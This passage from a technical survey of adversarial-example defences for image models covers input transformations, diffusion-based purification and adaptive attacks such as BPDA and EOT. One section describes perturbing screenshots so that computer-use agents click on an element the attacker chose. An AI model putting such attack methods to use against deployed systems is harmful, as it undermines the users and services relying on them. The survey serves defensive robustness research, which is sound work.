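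Buckman and colleagues tested thermometer encoding on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. They reported that it gave higher accuracy on adversarial examples than ordinary inputs did, with no loss on clean images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that, on CIFAR-10, a network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under Buckman and colleagues' direct attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made on another network. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the 80% reflects the weakness of the direct attack more than the strength of the encoding. The 67% from the unaware attacker is the better estimate of the network's robustness.

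### Masking, resizing and cropping at random

Random feature nullification sets some of the input to zero. In *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2016), Wang and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution to draw the share of features to delete, pick that share at random, and multiply the input by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, so that $g(x) = x \odot m$. They draw a new mask for every input, both in training and in use. Dropout, a common training technique, also disables parts of a network at random, but normally only during training.

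A mask that deletes half of the features removes half of the attacker's changes on average, but it also removes half of the evidence for the right label. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum, both shrink by the same factor and the balance between them is unchanged in expectation. The defence then relies on the chance of deleting a feature on which the attack depends. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) notes that deleting many features hurts accuracy, while deleting few will probably miss the attacker's changes, which in one earlier attack amounted to only 0.0004% of the features. The paper's own results with the method varied a good deal.

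Random resizing and padding keeps nearly all of a picture's content but moves it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of at most 330 by 330, then place it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 and fill the rest with zeros. This method gives 12,528 possible outcomes per picture and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

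Xie and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. With the random steps in place, clean accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.3%. Their unaware attacks were FGSM and two iterative methods: DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and C&W, the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The table gives accuracy on the attacked pictures for an ordinary network (Inception-v3) and an adversarially trained one.

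| Attack | Ordinary network | With random steps | Adversarially trained network | With random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The iterative attacks almost always fool the undefended networks but rarely succeed once the image has been shifted. Xie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that many small steps fit the perturbation so closely to one network and one pixel grid that it fails on others. They also enlarged images from 330 to 331 pixels, without randomness, and Inception-v3's accuracy against C&W rose from 2.6% to 97.8%.

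The aim of the attack probably matters as well. An attack such as DeepFool, which stops at the smallest successful change, leaves the picture barely across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. Xie and colleagues also tried changing only the brightness at random, which raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 0% to 79.4% against DeepFool, but only from 33.2% to 34.9% against FGSM at 2/255. The high scores against DeepFool therefore partly reflect how DeepFool works. An attacker allowed a larger change could push the picture further across the boundary without knowing anything about the defence.

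A public contest at the NIPS 2017 conference provided a broader test. Xie and colleagues added resizing and padding to an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each picture, some of them flipped. The system scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, where 1 means it classified every attacked picture correctly. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report, the entry came second among the defences. Every defence received the same attacked pictures, so the contest measured resistance to a wide range of general attacks, none of them fitted to this entry.

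Cropping with averaged predictions moves the content more drastically. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested a version in which the defender cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 picture, enlarges each to full size, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the predictions. Each crop covers 16% of the picture and enlarges its part of the perturbation about two and a half times, so neither the position nor the scale matches what the attacker planned for.

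### Five transformations on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues compared crop averaging with four other transformations: bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, JPEG compression at quality 75, total variation minimisation and image quilting. The last two are reconstruction defences because they return an estimate of the clean picture.

Total variation minimisation drops each pixel with probability one half and rebuilds the simplest picture that fits the rest. Let the mask $M$ be 1 for the pixels that remain and 0 elsewhere. The defender solves

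$$\min_{z}\; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of $z$, and $\lambda$ is 0.03. In a single row of pixels, the values 50, 50, 52, 50, 50 have a total variation of 4, and smoothing out the speck reduces it to zero. An edge from 50 to 200 contributes 150 whether it is sharp or gradual, so the defender gains nothing by blurring it. The method can thus remove small irregularities while keeping the main outlines, though it also wipes out some genuine texture.

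Image quilting rebuilds the input from patches of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean ImageNet photographs. For each part of the input, the program inserts either the closest patch in this database or a random one of the ten closest, and cuts the overlaps along the least visible seam. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, but the attacker can still influence which patches the program selects. Quilting in effect rounds each part of the input to a whole patch, so a change near a boundary can select a different patch, much as it can select a different brightness level when pixel values are rounded.

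Guo and colleagues tested ResNet-50, which classifies 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, against four attacks: FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. They measured the size of an attack by dividing the Euclidean length of the perturbation by that of the picture. Most of their exact figures are for a ratio of 0.06, which is roughly 6/255 per value if the perturbation is spread evenly.

They first added the transformations to an ordinary ResNet-50 at test time only. The attacker had this network's weights but did not know about the transformations. Without a defence, the attacks nearly always succeeded, except that FGSM failed on 10 to 20% of pictures. Crop averaging restored accuracy to 40 to 60%, while total variation minimisation and quilting reached only 30 to 40%.

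Guo and colleagues then trained new networks on transformed pictures and tested them on the same adversarial examples, which had been made using the ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy was much higher with every transformation. With quilting, it was 70% on clean pictures and 64 to 66% on attacked ones. In a third test, the attacker had access to the retrained network but still not to the transformation.

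| Defence and what the attacker has | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting, ordinary network | 70.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 64.1% |
| Quilting, retrained network | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Total variation, retrained network | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Cropping, retrained network | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
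| Adversarial training only, whole system | 80.3% | 69.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 22.2% |

The last row is not a fair comparison, as Guo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Adversarial training applies no transformation, so its attacker had the complete system, while the attackers in the other rows were missing a step. The adversarially trained network, which had trained on FGSM pictures, was strong against FGSM but weak against the other three attacks. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did poorly in the third test, and Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was particularly important for a strong defence.

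### Why retraining mattered

Retraining helped partly by getting the networks used to the transformed images, whether or not they had been attacked. A quilted photograph is full of seams and slightly wrong textures, which the ordinary ResNet-50 had not been trained on. Before retraining, quilting severely lowered accuracy on clean pictures, and accuracy then hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger. Most of the errors must therefore have come from the quilting itself. Crop averaging had an advantage in the first test because standard ResNet-50 training already includes random crops at different scales. Guo and colleagues retrained the networks partly to find out how much this advantage contributed to its better results.

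Retraining also replaces the weights, so the attacker in the second test was working on the wrong network as well as overlooking the transformation. The first two rows of the table show that when the attacker gets the retrained weights but still doesn't know about the quilting, accuracy with quilting falls by 26 to 34 percentage points. Quilting had looked particularly good against strong transferred attacks, but it did worse than cropping under all four attacks once the attacker had the retrained weights. Much of the apparent protection behind the 64 to 66% therefore came from keeping those weights secret.

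That secrecy may be hard to maintain. If the defender publishes the weights, or they leak, the same defence belongs in the second row of the table instead of the first.

### Newer models

Retraining is often impractical for vision foundation models, large general-purpose networks that many applications share without modification. *Dithering Defense* tests transformations that need no retraining, mainly on the smallest version of one such network, DINOv2. It proposes Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique, as a defence. The algorithm rounds each pixel value in turn to the nearest of $K$ levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. With $K = 3$, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255, so a pixel of 100 becomes 127.5. The algorithm then subtracts the surplus of 27.5 from those neighbours in fixed shares, which makes some of them more likely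 to round down. This keeps the average brightness of a small area close to the original. An optional blur then smooths away the dots that dithering leaves.

The attacks could change each value by at most 3/255 and ran for 50 steps. They included PGD, MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, and SIA. In SIA, the attacker makes copies of the picture, randomly resizes, rotates or adds noise to blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. The resulting perturbation tends to survive processing even when the attacker does not know which transformation is in use. The table gives classification accuracy on the PascalVOC photographs.

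| Transformation | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| JPEG | 94.6% | 52.7% | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| Rounding, 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 77.7% | 65.7% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 85.2% | 75.2% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.9% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

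None of these attackers knew about the transformation (a separate experiment covers one who did), yet JPEG's accuracy ranges from 52.7% down to 2.8%. Testing against PGD alone would have made JPEG look like a partial defence. Dithering with three levels beats plain rounding in every column, but blur alone provides most of the protection. Dithering before the blur adds only 0.4 points under PGD, but almost 10 under SIA. The best diffusion-based denoiser in the comparison did about as well under SIA, with 79.4%, but lowered clean accuracy to 80.6%.

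The ranking also depends on the task. When DINOv2 had to find photographs of the same building, blur alone scored 75.1 out of 100 under SIA, against 71.7 for dithering with blur. *Dithering Defense* also tests PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures. On questions whose answer is a number, SIA cut its accuracy from 72.7% to 32.4%, and three-level dithering raised it to 55.9%. But dithering also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, from 72.7% to 62.9%. On yes/no questions, accuracy on clean pictures fell much less, from 95.9% to 92.3%, perhaps because counting depends more on fine detail.

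*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) applies the same kind of test to models that operate computers. It attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, which take a screenshot and an instruction and return the place to click. The attacker could change each colour value in the screenshot by up to 16/255. One version of the attack only had to make the click miss the right element, and another had to move it to an element the attacker chose. After the attack was complete, Ran and Zhao applied either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a mild blur to the altered screenshots.

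| Model and transformation | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Click misses | Click lands on attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| UGround, none | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| UGround, blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

JPEG compression itself caused some of the remaining misses. Ran and Zhao counted misses among the 1,071 tasks that OS-Atlas had performed correctly on the original screenshots, and roughly 210 of these went wrong under attack. JPEG alone reduced the number of correct tasks by about 63, so at least that many of the 1,071 would have gone wrong without an attack. This affects the targeted results less, because a click displaced by compression will seldom land on the element that the attacker picked.

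JPEG does much better here than it did against SIA, even though the budget is five times as large, probably because MissClick's perturbations are closely fitted to one model. Without compression, perturbations computed on OS-Atlas made UGround miss only 17% of the time. Ran and Zhao did not include JPEG or blur in the optimisation, and they state that their results do not establish robustness against an attacker who does.

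### Ready-made attacks

Unaware attackers are a realistic threat. Anyone can download DINOv2, compute a harmful picture and submit it to many services built on the network without knowing how each one prepares its inputs. A service that blurs or dithers every picture would defeat most such attacks made with PGD, but would lose three or four points of clean accuracy. The same applies to adversarial examples made for a different model and then circulated.

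Tests with unaware attackers can also rule out a defence. SIA reduced accuracy with JPEG to 2.8%, which is enough to show that JPEG is inadequate at that perturbation budget. High accuracy is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because other perturbations may still survive the transformation. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that a search for such perturbations fooled a digit classifier on every image tried, even when the defence reduced each pixel to a single bit.

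## Tests of reconstruction against unaware attackers

Image quilting rebuilds a picture from stored patches, and total variation minimisation rebuilds it by making it smoother. Most later reconstruction defences use a network trained on clean pictures to replace each input with a plausible picture close to it. Early designers tested these defences mainly against attackers who did not know about them. Designers of defences based on diffusion models also began attacking the whole system, including the defence.

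The usual argument for reconstruction is geometric. Most combinations of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit look like static. *Security Matters* (2018) suggests that the meaningful ones may lie on a surface, or manifold, of only 10 or 50 dimensions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes one explanation of attacks, which is that they push the picture off this manifold. If so, reconstruction should undo the attack by moving the picture back.

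Suppose pictures have two pixels and the second is always twice as bright as the first. An attacker who adds 0.2 and −0.1 to the clean picture (1, 2) gets (1.2, 1.9). The nearest plausible picture is (1, 2), so the reconstruction is perfect. An attacker who adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets (1.1, 2.2), which is already plausible, so the defence does not change it. An unaware attacker has no reason to prefer the second kind of change. As with linear projections, a random change would lose about three quarters of its length on a 50-dimensional manifold. Gradients are not random directions, though, so more of the change may remain in a real attack.

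### Autoencoders, generators and missing pixels

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) used autoencoders, which are networks trained to output a copy of their input. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that training by default minimises the squared error $\|x - AE(x)\|_2^2$ averaged over the training pictures. These pictures are all clean, so the network should reproduce familiar shapes better than the noise an attacker adds.

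MagNet uses the autoencoder's copy of an input twice. Its detectors reject the input if the copy differs too much from it, or if the classifier's outputs for the two differ too much. Otherwise the "reformer" passes the copy to the classifier. MagNet should therefore reject inputs with large perturbations and repair those with small ones. In Meng and Chen's sample digits, the attacker's changes had no visible pattern, but the differences that remained after reforming were shaped like the digits. Much of the remaining error thus seems to come from the autoencoder's reconstruction.

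MagNet's accuracy was over 99% against nine of ten unaware attacks on MNIST. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the reformer achieved without the detectors. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against EAD, an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes small, even though the attacker was still unaware of the defence. Meng and Chen ran the C&W attack on the reformer, and every resulting example succeeded. Picking one of several autoencoders at random raised accuracy from 0% to 80%, if the attacker could not predict the choice.

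Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, searches for a replacement picture instead of computing one in a single pass. It uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. For each input $x$, the defence solves

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

by gradient descent from several random starting points, and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. Everything the classifier receives is therefore the generator's own work. The drawback is that a clean picture comes out wrong if the generator can't produce anything like it. Generators of this type often suffer from mode collapse, meaning that they leave out some kinds of picture altogether, and Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, list this among the usual explanations for the weak results of earlier purifiers.

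*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) also compresses images, but with a learned code. One network turns the 24 bits of each pixel into 12, and a second network reconstructs the image from them. During training, strong random noise is added to the code before its values are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The noise corrupts intermediate values, so the first network learns to use values near 0 and 1, which the defence can then round with little loss.

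The results depend heavily on the attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-50 with ComDefend added only at test time. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for every attack except C&W, which limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead.

| | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ComDefend | 91% | 84% | 41% | 88% | 87% |

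As with random resizing, ComDefend does best against DeepFool and C&W, which seek the smallest successful change. Iterated FGSM, which uses the whole perturbation budget, succeeds much more often. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, ComDefend scored 56% against FGSM but only 12% against the iterated version at the same budget. HGD, a denoiser trained on attacked and clean pictures, scored 36% against the iterated version, though its clean accuracy was 54% against ComDefend's 67%. Jia and colleagues report no attack that takes ComDefend into account.

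ME-Net, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues in 2019, deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps by assuming that the picture, treated as a matrix of numbers, has low rank, meaning that nearly every row is a weighted sum of a few basic rows. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of one row. If the first row is 10, 20, 30 and the second is 20, ?, 60, the missing value must be 40. If an attacker had changed that 40 to 48, deleting the pixel would remove the change. But if the attacker had instead changed the 20 in the first row to 24, and that pixel survived, the method would fill the gap with 48 and spread the error. In the comparison in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), ME-Net keeps 94% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures but only 15% under an adaptive attack.

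### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, first adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to take it out. The hope is that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. The defender chooses a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1, which sets the amount of noise, and computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value. The factor $\alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, at a rate set by the noise schedule $\beta$. The picture therefore fades as the noise rises.

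The second stage runs from $t^*$ back to 0 in many small steps, following

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w},$$

with $dt$ negative. Here $s_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, and $d\bar{w}$ is a small amount of fresh noise. Each step slightly undoes the fading, moves the picture in the direction of $s_\theta$ and adds some of the fresh noise. The classifier receives the picture that remains at time 0. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs training on attacks.

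### Choosing the noise level

The table shows what happens to a perturbation of 8/255 in the first stage. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, so the perturbation is 0.063 on their scale. The noise schedule is the usual one, with $\beta$ rising from 0.1 to 20. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which each image is a single pixel, −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the denoiser returns whichever value is nearer.

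| $t^*$ | Picture scaled by | Attacker's change | Noise | Noise ÷ change | Wrong class in the one-pixel case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.059 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.040 | 0.78 | 20 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 97 | 43% |

As DiffPure adds noise, it scales down the picture and the perturbation by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The method relies on the evidence for the class being much larger than the perturbation, which leaves a range of $t^*$ where the noise hides the perturbation but not the evidence. If $t^*$ is too large, the denoiser still returns a convincing picture, but it may show something else. The class of a real picture can be recovered from more noise than the one-pixel case suggests, because the evidence for it is spread over many pixels.

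The perturbation also survives the noise when $t^*$ is small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and at $t^* = 0.1$ the faded perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 3.3. The noise has a typical size of only 0.32 along any one direction, so someone who knew the perturbation's direction could still detect it easily. The ratio of perturbation to noise is about 2.8 at $t^* = 0.3$ and falls below 1 only at larger values. At small $t^*$, the noise hides the perturbation in each pixel without erasing it from the picture as a whole, so the denoiser has to remove it.

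Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about $t^*$. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as noise increases, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It doesn't show that they are close at the $t^*$ a defender would use. The second bounds the distance between the clean picture $x$ and the purified picture $\hat{x}$. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $B$ for the integral of $\beta$ from 0 to $t^*$, which grows with $t^*$. Then, except with a small probability $p$,

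$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_p\sqrt{e^{B}-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_s B.$$

The constant $C_p$ depends on $p$ and on the number of pixel values, and $C_s$ limits the size of $s_\theta$.

This bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, when the defence does nothing. For a CIFAR-10 picture at $t^* = 0.1$, the middle term alone exceeds 26, while an 8/255 perturbation has length 3.5. The theorem gives a reason to avoid large $t^*$, but it can't show that purification brings the picture closer to the original, so the best value has to be found by experiment. Nie and colleagues use $t^* = 0.3$ in their illustrations, on pictures attacked with a budget of 16/255.

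The main tests by Nie and colleagues were adaptive. The attacker differentiates through both stages of the defence, which would normally require storing every denoising step in memory. They avoid this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the first. Against AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, they reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 percentage points above the best adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points above it on ImageNet. Against an attack combining BPDA and EOT, they reported about 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later researchers measured much lower accuracy using better gradients.

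### Removing most of a perturbation

In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied how much of a perturbation a denoiser has to remove. Real denoisers also damage the picture, so to isolate the effect of removal, the researchers took the exact perturbation, deleted part of it, and added the rest to the clean picture. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and ResNet-152, which classifies 79% of clean pictures correctly.

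The perturbation was first deleted in randomly chosen places. With FGSM at 4/255 or 8/255, deleting half of it barely improved accuracy. Deleting 80% at 8/255 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Even at 1/255, deleting 80% left accuracy nearly 30 points below clean accuracy. Deleting whole patches at random did not help either.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up explains this fairly well. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum, keeping a random fifth of an 8/255 perturbation would have the same average effect as a full perturbation of 1.6/255. In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, Niu and colleagues found that full FGSM perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 16.4% and 11%, so the 17% is close to what one would expect. Removing 80% of the perturbation weakens the attack, but the network is still badly vulnerable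 to what remains.

Niu and colleagues next split the perturbation into frequency bands with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse brightness changes from fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Deleting only the coarse band or only the fine ones was not enough, but accuracy under PGD reached 70 to 72% when they treated low and high frequencies together. This result counts against defences that remove fine detail on the assumption that it contains most of the attack.

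They also tried removing the perturbation from the internal code of an autoencoder modelled on ComDefend. Under PGD, removing a quarter of the difference between the attacked and clean codes left accuracy practically unchanged, and removing three quarters brought it to about 48%.

These experiments show that how much of a perturbation a defence removes and how clean the result looks are both poor measures of the defence. They don't rule out denoising, because a good denoiser might remove the particular fifth of the perturbation that causes the misclassification, which random deletion usually misses.

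### JPEG and learned purifiers under the same attacks

Niu and colleagues also compared complete defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. WD+SR removes noise with wavelets, then sharpens the picture with a super-resolution network. NRP is a network trained to purify attacked pictures. ACM, their own method, compresses coarse and fine features separately and reconstructs the picture from them.

| Defence | Clean | MI-FGSM, 2/255 | MI-FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
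|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 44.8% | 6.3% | 56.0% | 27.1% |
| WD+SR | 74.2% | 20.9% | 4.1% | 27.6% | 7.1% |
| NRP | 74.1% | 29.7% | 6.1% | 37.7% | 21.2% |
| ACM | 70.0% | 58.2% | 35.4% | 62.5% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial training | 45.4% | 46.7% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 44.8% |

The attacker here was probably unaware of the defence, because Niu and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which the attacker had full access. The last row also suggests this, where the adversarially trained network lost less than one point under PGD at 8/255. Such a small loss would be very surprising if the attack had been computed on that network. The perturbations most likely came from the undefended ResNet-152.

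JPEG is more accurate than both WD+SR and NRP under these two attacks at every budget tested, and slightly more accurate on clean pictures. A defence that uses a learned model of clean pictures therefore does not always do better than a fixed compression rule, even against an unaware attacker. ACM is much more accurate than JPEG on attacked pictures, but five points less accurate on clean ones.

In the full-access experiment, ACM kept 58.7% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 59.0% under the ordinary PGD attack at the same limit. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the full-access attacker had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label per picture, which is much harder than producing any wrong label. The small difference therefore doesn't show that knowing the defence hardly helps an attacker.

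### Three purifiers from 2026

NADD, TARO and AMRM-Pure each deal differently with the trade-off that $t^*$ creates in DiffPure.

Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD to use far more noise, with a standard deviation of 16, several times the whole brightness range. Little of the picture would survive this, so each early denoising step also pulls the result towards the original input plus a random vector whose length lies between $\kappa_{\min}$ and $\kappa_{\max}$. NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising.

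If the input contains a perturbation, however, the pull brings it back. Nguyen and colleagues therefore stop pulling when the noise has fallen to about 0.6. When they never stopped, robust accuracy was close to zero. The stopping point serves much the same purpose as $t^*$ in DiffPure, and stopping earlier, at a higher noise level, lowers clean accuracy. With 38 steps, their proof guarantees a probability of only about 0.5% that results stay outside the inner edge of the ring.

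TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combines several noise levels. In each round it adds a little noise to one copy of the picture and more to another, and denoises both. The first result, $u_f$, keeps more detail but possibly also more of the attack. The second, $u_c$, is smoother. The picture then moves towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

With $\gamma = 1.5$, a pixel that is 100 in the smooth version and 110 in the detailed one gets a target of 115, which is higher than both. Under PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 74% at $\gamma = 0.5$, 87% at 1.5 and 56% at 3. Clean accuracy was lowest at 0.5, which suggests that the smooth version lacks details that the classifier needs.

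Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a model that hides some patches of a picture and predicts them from the rest. They observed that perturbations make these predictions much worse, because the model starts drawing on unrelated patches. Their defence changes the input to reduce the prediction error $L_{\text{rec}}$:

$$x^{s} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x^{s-1} - \lambda \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})),\ \eta\big),$$

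where $\lambda$ is the step size and $\eta$ limits the total change. This is PGD with the sign reversed and a different loss. Dou and colleagues prove that large shifts in the model's attention to patches imply a large prediction error. A low error therefore limits such shifts, but it doesn't prove that the perturbation has gone or that the label is right. They tested a plain masked autoencoder and MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also predicts hidden patches, and fine-tuned further versions of both using the classifier's loss.

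All three groups used adaptive attacks on the purifier and classifier together. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 classifiers and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The DiffPure figures come from Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 93.4% | 88.3% | 71.1% |
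| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 92.0% | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |

The PGD column does not rank the defences fairly because the attacks differed. Nguyen and colleagues ran 200 steps and averaged gradients over 20 random draws, as did Dou and colleagues. Wesego and Rooshenas also used 20 draws, but ran only 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the whole purification. Their AutoAttack test, on 128 pictures, used the full gradient and brought TARO down to 71.1%. For NADD and AMRM-Pure, PGD was the stronger attack. Since any successful attack counts against a defence, the lower figure in each row is the better estimate.

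TARO did worse under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where its accuracy was 69.2%. Adding a penalty on disagreement between the two denoised versions raised this to 89.0%, again with the one-step approximation. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy for NADD under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure.

Wesego and Rooshenas also tested TARO on images with ordinary corruptions not made by an attacker. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, TARO raised a larger classifier's accuracy from 45.6% to 92.0%. On images with altered brightness, which the classifier already handled well, TARO lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 91.3%.

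## Tests of encodings and randomness against attackers who know the defence

In most early tests of rounding, compression and random resizing, the attacks did not account for the defence. An attacker who knows about it can look for changes to the input that survive the transformation, but first has to deal with gradient masking. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, and a random step produces a different one on every run, but attackers can work around both problems.

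### Replacing or averaging the gradient

A gradient attacker uses the defence twice, forwards to find out what the classifier receives and then backwards to find out how to change the pixels. Only the backward pass needs a derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore run the real defence forwards and put a smooth stand-in in its place on the way back. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Rounding and JPEG return something close to their input, so for them the simplest stand-in is the function that changes nothing, whose derivative is 1. The estimate is then

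$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed picture and applies it to the original pixels.

Suppose the defence rounds brightness to 3 bits, so that a pixel of 96 becomes 109, and darkening the pixel would increase the classifier's loss. The true gradient is zero, so ordinary PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. With BPDA, the attacker darkens it by 2 at a time, to 94, 92 and 90. The first two steps do not change the classifier's input. The third crosses the boundary at 91, and the rounded value drops from 109 to 73, although the pixel has changed by only 6.

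For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the transformation $t$. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

Suppose a defence shifts each picture left or right at random, and the gradient for one pixel is +3 after a left shift and −1 after a right shift. An attacker who relies on single draws will brighten the pixel on some steps and darken it on others. The average gradient is +1, so brightening the pixel helps the attack on average. The attacker can estimate this average by sampling shifts from the same distribution, without predicting the next draw. A usable classifier must also give mostly the same answer from draw to draw, so the attacker has a stable average to work on.

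### Accuracy before and after

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers argued that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven depended on missing, random or unstable gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially. The table shows the results for three encodings and for the transformations that Guo and colleagues compared, including image quilting and total variation minimisation.

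| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet, relative $\ell_2$ size 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |

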